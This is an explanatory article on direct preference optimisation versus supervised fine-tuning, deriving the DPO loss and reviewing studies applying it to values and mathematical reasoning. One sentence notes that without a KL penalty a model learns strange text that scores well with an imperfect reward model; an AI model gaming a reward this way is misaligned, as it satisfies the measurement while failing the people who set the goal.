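# Using preference optimisation to improve on supervised fine-tuning in language models

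## Supervised fine-tuning, preference pairs, and what each was for until 2023

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. Developers first train it on an enormous body of ordinary writing, then on much smaller, curated collections that shape how it responds to requests. Much of this later training uses two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example answers and train the model to make them more probable. In preference optimisation, they collect pairs of answers to the same request, mark the better answer in each pair, and train the model to favour it. Until about 2023, most practitioners used preference optimisation as a finishing step, to fit an already competent model to people's values and tastes. From 2024, researchers also used it to improve accuracy in mathematics, programming and other reasoning tasks, where the obvious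 alternative was SFT on more example answers.

### From a base model to an assistant

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer starts from random parameters and trains the network to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across large text corpora. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, calls the result a base model and the training that follows post-training. A base model has learned a great deal but makes a poor assistant, because it continues a request as it would any other text. In an example from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), a prompt in French requested a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, and GPT-3, OpenAI's base model, responded with three more writing assignments.

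SFT is usually the first cure. The developer assembles a dataset $D$ of prompts $x$ with example answers $y$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the whole answer $y$ after the prompt $x$. A model writes one token at a time, so this probability is a product over tokens and its logarithm is a sum:

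$$\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

These sums run to large negative numbers. An answer of sixty tokens, each with a probability of about 37%, has a log-probability of −60.

The SFT loss raises the probability of every token in the example, so a mistaken step in a worked solution becomes more likely along with the sound steps around it. The loss also contains no information about which other answers are bad. Since probabilities sum to one, making the example more likely must make some other answers less likely, but the loss doesn't specify which. For mathematics and code, the example answer usually includes a chain of thought, the written intermediate steps a model produces before its final answer, and SFT trains the model to imitate these steps as well as the result.

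### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, the chosen answer $y_w$ (winner) and the rejected answer $y_l$ (loser). *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) distinguishes SFT from preference optimisation by their targets, which are a curated answer for SFT and a ranking for preference optimisation. In an example from Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, two answers both explain gradient descent correctly, but one keeps to the two sentences the user wanted and the other runs to a page. An SFT example can show the short answer, but only the pair records that the long one is worse. Pairs are also easier to produce than demonstrations, because a reviewer can often pick the clearer of two explanations without being able to write a good one. Their weakness is that when the chosen answer is shorter, friendlier and more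 accurate, the label doesn't show which of these differences made it the preferred one.

To learn from such labels one needs a model of how they arise, and the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It supposes that each answer has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the probability of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

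$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, and the most widely used method of preference optimisation depends on this fact. The reward is a modelling device, and *From Approximation to Emergence* warns against equating it with human values.

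The older method of training on preferences is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer trains a separate network, the reward model, to predict the preference labels. The language model then writes answers, and the developer adjusts it towards those the reward model scores highly, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). These answers are on-policy data, meaning that they come from the model being trained ("policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for that model). Answers from any other source are off-policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the newer method, generates no new answers during training, as *Large Language Models* (2026) notes, so it can run entirely on pairs that other models wrote. Even pairs sampled from the model itself become off-policy as training changes it.

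Tasks with checkable answers allow a third option, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model attempts a problem, a program compares the final number with the known solution or runs the code against tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. A common algorithm for this, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several attempts at one problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Researchers often report the results as pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem on one attempt in ten, its chance of success is 10% at k = 1 and about 65% at k = 10. Training can raise pass@1 just by making a model more consistent at problems it could already solve occasionally, and measuring pass@k at larger k helps to distinguish this from learning to solve new problems.

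### Deriving the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the goal that RLHF already had. One wants a model $\pi$ whose answers earn a high reward and which stays close to a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy that is usually the SFT model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

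The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the new model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The penalty is needed because a reward model only approximates the judgements of the people who labelled its data, and without the penalty the language model will learn to produce strange text that scores well.

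Write the divergence out, and the quantity to maximise for one prompt becomes the average of $r - \beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximum into a minimum, and since $r/\beta = \log\exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}\right]$$

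The denominator is almost a probability distribution over answers; it only fails to sum to one. Call its sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

We now minimise the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z(x)$. $Z(x)$ does not depend on $\pi$, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are equal. The best model is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference model with the probabilities of good answers scaled up, those of bad answers scaled down, and the result renormalised.

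That is a solution on paper only, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues got round it by reading the equation backwards. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

Now put this into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both answers in a pair follow the same prompt, so both rewards contain the same term $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the subtraction removes it. What is left involves only probabilities that a computer can evaluate. Replace the ideal $\pi^*$ with the model under training, take the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed label, and the result is the DPO loss:

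$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) removes the reward model and the sampling. Each training step needs four log-probabilities, one for each answer under both the model being trained and the reference model. The loss has no separate KL penalty, but *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) observes that the penalty is still implicit, through the reference model inside the logarithms.

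### What the loss does to each answer

It helps to name the quantity that $\beta$ multiplies. The margin, $\Delta$, is how much more the chosen answer has gained in log-probability than the rejected one, relative to the reference model. For a single pair the loss is then $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ and its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)\,\Big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big]$$

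Training moves against the gradient, so the first term in the brackets raises the probability of the chosen answer, as an SFT step on that answer would, and the second lowers the probability of the rejected answer, the reverse of an SFT step. The factor $\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ is the probability that the current model, treated as a reward model, assigns to the wrong ordering, so updates are large for pairs the model still ranks badly and small for those it has already separated. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, the model's text could degenerate.

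In one example pair with $\beta = 0.1$, the model and the reference model are identical before training, and both give the chosen answer a log-probability of −60 and the rejected answer −50. The margin is 0, so the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Some training steps later, the model gives the chosen answer −58 and the rejected answer −55.

| | Reference model | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
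| Chosen answer | −60 | −58 | +2 |
| Rejected answer | −50 | −55 | −5 |
| Margin | 0 | 7 | +7 |
| Scaled margin ($\beta\Delta$) | 0 | 0.7 | +0.7 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.403 | −0.290 |

The loss has fallen by about two fifths, and the weight on the pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.33. The rejected answer is still about twenty times ($e^3$) more probable than the chosen one, down from about 22,000 times at the start. DPO rewards improvement on the reference model, so a model can do well on the loss while still giving the rejected answer a higher probability. The loss also doesn't depend on how the margin came about. If the chosen answer's log-probability had fallen to −63 and the rejected answer's to −60, the margin would still be 7 and the loss 0.403, even though both answers would have become less likely. Researchers later named this fall in the chosen answer's probability likelihood displacement.

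The constant $\beta$ controls how strongly the model is penalised for moving away from the reference model. In the original objective, $\beta$ multiplies this penalty directly. In the loss, it multiplies the margin. A modelled preference of 90% requires a scaled margin of about 2.2, which means an unscaled margin of 22 when $\beta$ is 0.1 but only 4.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5. With a larger $\beta$, a smaller shift therefore satisfies the loss, and the updates shrink sooner.

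### Skills from imitation, manner from preferences

The mathematics allows preferences about anything, but practice narrowed them, largely because InstructGPT, by Ouyang and colleagues, became the template for assistants. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and worked in three steps. First, the contractors wrote demonstrations, which together with some prompts from OpenAI's customers gave about 13,000 training prompts for SFT. Second, the contractors ranked four to nine model answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs, and the researchers fitted a reward model to these pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. Third, they used PPO to train the SFT model against that reward on 31,000 prompts, with a KL penalty for diverging from the original SFT model.

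Contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the SFT model of the same size about 73% of the time, and they preferred even the 1.3-billion-parameter version to plain GPT-3 at 175 billion. On tasks where the prompt supplies all the needed information, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. However, it scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests of ability, including the reading-comprehension sets SQuAD and DROP, HellaSwag (which tests for the sensible continuation of a passage) and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". Raising the KL penalty never fully restored the DROP and SQuAD scores, and it reduced the reward considerably. Mixing ordinary pretraining updates into the PPO stage worked better. It reduced the losses on every dataset and raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's score, but SQuAD,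 DROP and translation still lagged. Practitioners could reasonably conclude that preference training put a model's existing abilities at risk.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared the base model with the model after human-feedback training on the multiple-choice parts of a range of professional and academic exams. The base model averaged 73.7% and the trained model 74.0%, and OpenAI concluded that exam ability comes mainly from pretraining. After the training, scores rose on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but calibration got worse, so the model's confidence in an answer no longer matched its chance of being right.

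That comparison is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. It compares a base model with a finished one, so any separate effects of SFT and the preference stage could cancel out. The exams were multiple choice, which makes improvements in chain of thought harder to detect. The feedback OpenAI describes also concerned following users' intent and declining dangerous requests. If a model isn't rewarded for solving harder calculus problems, we should expect its calculus scores to stay flat, even if the training method could raise them.

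Some researchers went further and denied that even SFT taught much. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining and that later stages teach a model which format to use with people. Its evidence was a model tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples in the style of a helpful assistant. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) objected that this line of work mostly tested chat, where superficial changes in style can make a large difference, and left it unclear how post-training affects reasoning on specific tasks. The argument has been hard to settle partly because, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) argues, nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. Whether SFT taught skills or only drew out existing ones,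 the remaining role for preference data was to teach manner and values.

The first tests of DPO also used tasks with no answer that a program could mark right or wrong. Rafailov and colleagues tried it on controlling the sentiment of film reviews, summarising Reddit posts, and single-turn dialogue. They also compared it with continued SFT, which is further supervised training on the chosen answers alone. This comparison became important later, because if continued SFT matches a preference method, the rejected answers were unnecessary. In their experiments, continued SFT barely improved on the SFT model.

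In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) ran the same control on a chat assistant, using a recipe that small teams could copy. They took Mistral 7B, an open base model, and trained it by SFT on about 200,000 dialogues generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5. They built the preference pairs from UltraFeedback, a set of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from various models, rated by GPT-4. The top-rated answer became the chosen one, and one of the other three, picked at random, became the rejected one. They then applied DPO with $\beta = 0.1$. Each run took two to four hours on 16 graphics processors. To see which parts mattered, they trained four versions, with a single pass over the data at each stage, and scored them on two chat tests marked by GPT-4, MT-Bench (from 1 to 10) and AlpacaEval (the share of wins against an older OpenAI model).

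| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8 |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7 |
| SFT, then continued SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.5 |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1 |

The first row shows why SFT became the standard first step. Without it, the model never learned the chat format and trailed off into strings of the markers that separate speakers. The last two rows use the same prompts and chosen answers, but continued SFT made the model worse on both tests and DPO did not. A plausible reason is that a top-rated answer is only the best of four, and imitation copies its faults too. DPO's advantage over SFT alone is less certain than Tunstall and colleagues' phrase "a large increase in both benchmarks" implies. On AlpacaEval it is 0.4 points, with an uncertainty of about 1.2 on each score. They also acknowledge that GPT-4, as a judge, favours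 wordy answers and models trained on its own output.

Their final model, after three passes of DPO, scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, ahead of Meta's Llama 2 chat model, which is ten times the size. It remained much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and coding. In one sample dialogue, which they admit to having cherry-picked, a company invests $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next. The SFT model gave the total as $16,000, while the DPO model wrote out the steps and correctly reached $12,000. When the prompt extended the pattern to a third year, the DPO model correctly calculated that year's investment as $2,000 but again gave the total as $12,000, when it should be $14,000. Training on general chat preferences may therefore have encouraged the model to show its working without making the working reliable.

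*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) still follows the old description, listing helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty and style as the behaviours that preference tuning typically targets, though it also allows for "task-specific objectives". In the same year, the developers of Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, rejected the division of labour.

### Which stage sets a model's values

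If preference training serves to teach values, a model's values should shift when that training starts. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Drifts* with 550 questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They drew the prompts from PRISM, an existing collection written by people in 75 countries, and reworded statements as questions. They put the questions to models at many points during post-training, and GPT-4o then classified each reply as supporting, neutral or opposing. The researchers defined a model's "value" on a topic as its average mix of these stances, which is a thin notion of a value but can be measured repeatedly. On a sample of 100 replies, two of the researchers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 92% of the time.

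Most of the change in stance came early in SFT. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, raised the probability of a neutral reply on immigration by 0.38, and it was already near its peak after 9% of the run. Training the same base model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions, raised the probability of a neutral reply by only 0.01 and that of a supportive reply by 0.15. The data accounts for the difference, though neither dataset was built to instil opinions. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those in Alpaca supported immigration.

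Preference training on UltraFeedback and on HH-RLHF, another widely used set, then changed stances rather little. On the three topics for which Bhatia and colleagues tabulate results with UltraFeedback, DPO moved no stance by more than 0.13. They call the drift minimal to none, which is slightly too strong, because SimPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model, raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had moved support on immigration. Still, the general pattern held across algorithms, and Bhatia and colleagues explained it with their next experiment. In the standard datasets, the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same stance and differ in length, tone or wording. They therefore had a model write a new pair of answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supportive answer was the chosen one, DPO raised support for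 immigration by 0.53, SimPO raised it by 0.15, and PPO had no effect. With the labels reversed, DPO moved the model against the lean that SFT had left, but only part of the way towards opposition.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, found a similar resistance to change using a different method. They used SFT on 200 survey questions that most Democrats and most Republicans in the United States answer differently to produce eleven versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, ranging from almost wholly Republican answers to almost wholly Democratic ones. Then they tried to bring each version back to the middle. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture worked for every version. DPO on a balanced mixture left the models close to where they were, and an extreme model needed a clear majority of opposing opinions in the data to return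 to the middle. SFT and the training sequences that ended in DPO also exaggerated any imbalance in the data, more than the sequences that ended in GRPO did.

There is also some evidence from larger models. In 2026 Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared production versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with versions that had received only pretraining and SFT, and found that they behaved very similarly on tests of refusals, cheating and ethical dilemmas. The team limited the claim to Gemini. One reader suggested that Google DeepMind's reinforcement learning for safety might simply be weak, and another pointed out that the comparison does not separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining. Both points are fair, and the later stages of Gemini's training also do not use DPO.

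The assumption about values was therefore wrong, because demonstrations set a model's stances whether or not anyone intends it, and preference pairs shift those stances when the two answers differ in stance. The same reasoning applies to skill. Pairs that differ in tone do little to improve a model's arithmetic, so the flat exam scores of 2023 may reflect what labellers were comparing more than any limit of the method. Pairs that contrast a correct solution with one containing an error would train that skill more directly.

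## Early 2024: turning worked solutions into preference pairs

Pairs of that kind don't require a subjective judgement, because a program can check a solution's final number, as in RLVR. GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, has 7,473 training problems with step-by-step solutions, and MATH, a harder collection of competition problems, has another 7,500. Developers had already been using such solutions as SFT examples, and the same solutions could serve as the chosen answers in preference pairs. In the first half of 2024, several research groups worked out ways to produce the rejected answers.

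### Rejecting the model's own answer

The easiest source of worse answers is the model being trained. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) introduces SPIN, a method that uses this idea. SPIN takes a prompt $x$ and its answer $y$ from the SFT dataset and has the current model, $\pi_t$, write its own answer $y'$. It treats $y$ as the chosen answer and $y'$ as the rejected one, labelling them by their source alone without checking that $y'$ is worse. Training on these pairs produces a new model, which writes the rejected answers for the next round. The loss is DPO's, with $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$ and $\pi_t$ as the reference model.

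In one example, the prompt was a question about how most commuters in Southampton travel. The dataset's answer opened with a disclaimer about current data and then named buses. The SFT model's answer gave exact, probably invented percentages for cars, public transport, bicycles and walking. After one round of SPIN, the model's answer described the town's transport without percentages.

Chen and colleagues also worked out where this process leads. If each round of training were perfect, the next model would be

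$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

Here $p_{\text{data}}$ is the distribution of the dataset's answers. Training tends to move each answer's probability under the model toward its value under $p_{\text{data}}$, and the updates stop once the two distributions match. The SFT loss is minimised at the same point, so SPIN and SFT share a target, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the dataset limits how good the result can be. Any advantage of SPIN must come from getting closer to that target in practice. This is plausible because the rejected samples show where the model currently puts too much probability, information that SFT examples don't provide.

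The SPIN experiments started from the SFT version of Zephyr and used 50,000 prompts from the dialogues it had been trained on. Four rounds of SPIN raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 26.76% to 38.97%, with about two thirds of the gain in the first round. Another pass of SFT on the dialogues instead lowered it to 25.85%, while DPO on UltraFeedback reached 33.43%. Because SPIN's data were chat dialogues rather than worked mathematics, the 12-point rise more likely reflects ability that the SFT model was using badly than any new skill in arithmetic. SPIN's labelling rule also suits mathematics poorly, because it always rejects the model's own solution, which is often correct.

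### Corrupting a single step

In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) split worked solutions into steps. GSM8K solutions average about four and a half steps, so the training set yields 34,197 examples. In each, the prompt is the question plus the correct steps so far, and the chosen answer is the true next step. They tried two ways of producing the rejected answer. The first, digit corruption, replaces each digit in the true step with a random one. The second prompts a weaker language model to write the next step.

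One training problem concerns Natalia, who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks for the total. Its three steps give three pairs for each source:

| Prompt | Chosen step | Rejected: digit corruption | Rejected: weaker model (in substance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 48/2 = 24 clips in May | 32/4 = 19 clips in May | 48 in April, half as many in May, so 24 |
| Question and step 1 | 48+24 = 72 clips altogether | 25+98 = 12 clips altogether | 24 in April |
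| Question and steps 1–2 | The solution is 72 | The solution is 13 | 24 in April, so 24 in May |

The weaker model here is the chat version of Llama 2 7B, and its first step is correct. A preference pair that rejects this step would train against sound reasoning. Lahlou and colleagues saw this risk, so they also corrupted the digits in the weaker models' steps.

They mainly used Falcon2-11B, an open base model. They gave it three passes of SFT on the true steps, then one pass of DPO on the digit-corrupted pairs with $\beta = 0.2$. Besides GSM8K, they tested it on AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, and on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions. These runs used no training data from either AQuA or ARC.

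| Falcon2-11B, accuracy (%) | GSM8K (1,319 questions) | AQuA (254) | ARC (1,172) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 54.66 | 31.50 | 76.11 |
| SFT | 55.43 | 30.71 | 75.60 |
| SFT, then DPO | 58.91 | 35.04 | 76.02 |

On GSM8K, SFT solved only ten more problems than the base model, while DPO solved about 46 more than SFT alone. The transfer results are much weaker. DPO led SFT by 11 questions on AQuA, which has only 254 questions, so each score has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points. The SFT baseline was also weak on AQuA, since the model scored 33.46% with one pass of SFT instead of three, which cuts DPO's lead to four questions. On ARC, DPO only recovered most of what SFT had lost.

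Two features of the design weaken even the GSM8K result. Lahlou and colleagues chose their training settings by accuracy on the GSM8K test set, which inflates the scores of all the trained models, probably DPO's most, since it had more settings to tune. They also left out the continued-SFT control, so extra training alone may explain part of the gain. The gains in their abstract, 8.47% on GSM8K and 18.73% on AQuA, are relative increases over the base model and come from other runs. The GSM8K gain is 4.6 percentage points, from a run with three rejected steps for every chosen one, and the AQuA gain is 5.9 points, from a run trained on AQuA's own problems.

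Steps corrupted with random digits worked better for mathematics than steps from a weaker model. Pairs from Llama 7B brought the GSM8K score to 56.10%, and pairs from the smaller Gemma 2B brought it to 53.68%, below the base model. A plausible reason is that a digit-corrupted step differs from the correct one only in its numbers, so the pair contrasts only the arithmetic, whereas another model's step also differs in wording. On ARC the order was reversed, and the Llama pairs reached 77.05%.

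Lahlou and colleagues used the same digit-corrupted pairs to compare DPO with three of its variants. DPO scored 58.91%, ahead of IPO (56.40%), which aims for a fixed margin; ORPO (55.42%), which merges SFT and preference training into one loss; and KTO (54.59%), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad. The comparison was uneven, however, because it used DPO's learning rate for IPO and KTO, and the best rate found for ORPO was $10^{-8}$, 800 times smaller than DPO's. A model barely changes at that rate, and ORPO's score is within 0.01 points of the SFT model's. The results are therefore little evidence against KTO and almost none against ORPO.

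*PORT*, from June 2024, was not the first paper to use preference optimisation for reasoning, although Lahlou and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, it was. Two papers had already done so in April. *Self-Explore* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applied DPO to individual steps of GSM8K and MATH solutions, and Iterative RPO, which *PORT* cites as concurrent work, trained on pairs of competing chains of thought. *PORT* did contribute a way of making pairs that requires almost no resources.

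### Finding the first real mistake

A model may gain more from mistakes it actually makes than from ones it might never write, such as 25+98 = 12. Hwang and colleagues sampled 100 solutions per problem from a fine-tuned model and used the correct ones for a further round of SFT. In each wrong solution, they looked for the "first pit", the first step from which none of the model's four sampled continuations reached the right answer. They used that step alone as the rejected answer and a complete correct continuation from the step before it as the chosen one.

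With DeepSeek-Math 7B, a model pretrained on mathematics, this method scored 78.47% on GSM8K and 37.68% on MATH. DPO on whole solutions, which pairs a correct attempt with an incorrect one, scored 74.83% and 34.92%, and improved on its starting model by only 0.1 points on MATH.

*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024), published in June, describes a similar method in which GPT-4 or a person locates the error. Suppose, for example, that a model answers the question about Natalia in three steps: 48/2 = 24 clips in May; 48−24 = 24 clips altogether; the answer is 24.

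1. The model attempts every problem in numbered steps, and the researchers keep the attempts with a wrong final answer. The correct total is 72, so they keep this one.
2. GPT-4 or a person checks the steps in order and stops at the first wrong one. Here that is the second step, which becomes the rejected answer.
3. The model receives the question and the correct first step, and writes several new continuations. From one that ends in 72, the researchers take the next step, perhaps "48+24 = 72 clips altogether", as the chosen answer. They may also need to discard a chosen step that is itself wrong, since a faulty step can still lead to the right total.

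The loss is the same as DPO's, except that it compares single steps instead of whole answers and adds the correct steps before them to the prompt. Natalia's correct first step is part of the prompt, so the loss doesn't push its probability down, as whole-solution DPO might. If two solutions open with identical words, those words cancel in the margin, but separately sampled solutions usually phrase even their correct steps differently. DPO then lowers the probability of every step in the failed solution, including those after the error, such as "the answer is 24", which follows correctly from the line before it.

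Lai and colleagues trained their models by SFT on 299,000 solutions and then built about 10,000 step-level pairs. In a smaller comparison, they used 5,000 pairs each for DPO and Step-DPO.

| Accuracy on MATH (%) | SFT | DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 5,000 pairs | Step-DPO, 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 54.8 | 55.0 | 55.8 | 55.8 |
| Qwen2 72B | 61.7 | 62.5 | 64.1 | 64.7 |

Each score has a sampling error of about 0.7 points, so the results for the 7-billion-parameter model are barely distinguishable, and the stronger evidence comes from the larger model. Lai and colleagues suggest that larger models have more unused potential. On the smaller model, the model's own corrections gave 55.8% and GPT-4's gave 55.1%. They take this as support for on-policy data, arguing that GPT-4's phrasing is improbable under the model and therefore hard to learn. The argument is reasonable,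 but a gap of 0.7 points is weak evidence for it. Like *PORT*, the study does not test continued SFT on the chosen steps.

How much text each half of the pair should contain also remained unsettled. When Hwang and colleagues cut the chosen answer to its first step, as Step-DPO does, their MATH score fell from 37.68% to 35.76%. It fell to 36.82% when they instead rejected the pit and everything after it. Lahlou and colleagues found the opposite for chosen answers, where using a single step scored about 1.3 points higher on GSM8K than using the rest of the solution. But their longer pairs ended in the same correct steps on both sides, so the two experiments don't test quite the same thing.

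### What a wrong solution reveals

In *RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) explain why failed attempts can help even when correct solutions are available. They start from the fact that a solution with the right final answer can still contain wrong steps. In one example, Betty wants a wallet that costs $100 and has half the money. Her parents give her $15 and her grandparents twice as much, so she still needs $5. A model's solution added the gifts to $45, then stated that Betty needs 100×2 = $200 in total, then ignored this line and arrived at $5 anyway. A program that checks the final number accepts this solution, and SFT on it makes the model more likely to write the line about $200. When Setlur and colleagues inserted such steps into correct solutions, SFT on the altered solutions produced a worse model than SFT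 on the originals.

To tell useful steps from useless ones, they borrow two quantities from reinforcement learning. The value $Q_i$ of step $i$ is the probability of reaching the right answer when the model continues from that step, and sampling some continuations gives an estimate of it. The advantage is the change that the step brings about:

$$A_i = Q_i - Q_{i-1}$$

Suppose the model solves the Natalia problem 70% of the time from the question alone, 80% after the correct first step, and 5% after then writing 48−24 = 24. The advantages of the two steps are then +0.10 and −0.75. The large drop marks the second step as critical, meaning that the model rarely recovers from a mistake there. Correct solutions also contain the second step, but nothing in them distinguishes it from the routine steps around it.

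Setlur and colleagues then proved a link between these advantages and DPO. The theorem concerns pairs that share their opening steps and differ in the next one, with the preference between the two steps following their advantages. On such pairs, DPO has the same optimum as this objective:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i \log\pi(y_i\mid x, y_{<i})\,\exp\!\left(\frac{A_i}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

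Without the exponential factor, this would be SFT on everything the model writes, right or wrong. The factor gives each step its own weight. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first step above would count 1.22 times and the mistaken second step 0.22 times. Step-level preference training can therefore be seen as selective imitation, in which the wrong solutions help determine the weights.

They had GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro write new problems with solutions, and trained DeepSeek-Math 7B and Llama 2 7B on sets of increasing size. SFT on the fine-tuned model's own correct solutions did as well as SFT on twice as many of the original problems. A version of step-level DPO close to that of Hwang and colleagues matched SFT on eight times as many. Whole-solution DPO didn't improve on SFT, even after the researchers tuned $\beta$.

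The eight-fold figure is impressive partly because SFT improved so slowly with more data. Its error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K and $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH, where $D$ is the number of examples. At those rates, eight times the data removes about 27% of the errors on GSM8K and about 10% on MATH. The figure also counts only problems from the stronger models and leaves out the computing needed to sample continuations from every step of eight wrong solutions per problem.

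The theory fits the practice only approximately. The theorem requires the chosen and rejected answers to share their opening steps, but in practice the chosen answer is a complete correct solution and the rejected answer is a wrong solution cut off at its worst step, so their opening steps can differ. Setlur and colleagues tested the mechanism more directly by applying step-level DPO to the model that had learned the planted useless steps, which raised its accuracy by more than 6%. Pass@5 also improved in the main experiments, so the models were not just becoming more consistent. In a toy task of finding paths through a graph, step-level DPO gave no benefit when it started from an SFT model that had memorised its training data, because the sampled continuations no longer showed which step was weak.

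### Later use on stronger models

All of these scores are now out of date. In the comparison that Lai and colleagues published in June 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o already solved 95.8% of GSM8K, the benchmark on which digit corruption had brought Falcon2-11B to 59%. The same paper gives an early indication of how the method works on models with more thorough post-training. Step-DPO raised the MATH score of Qwen2-72B-Instruct, the developer's finished version, from 69.4% to 70.8%, about half the gain it brought to Lai and colleagues' own SFT version of that model. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, Qwen2-72B-Instruct solved four problems after Step-DPO, down from five.

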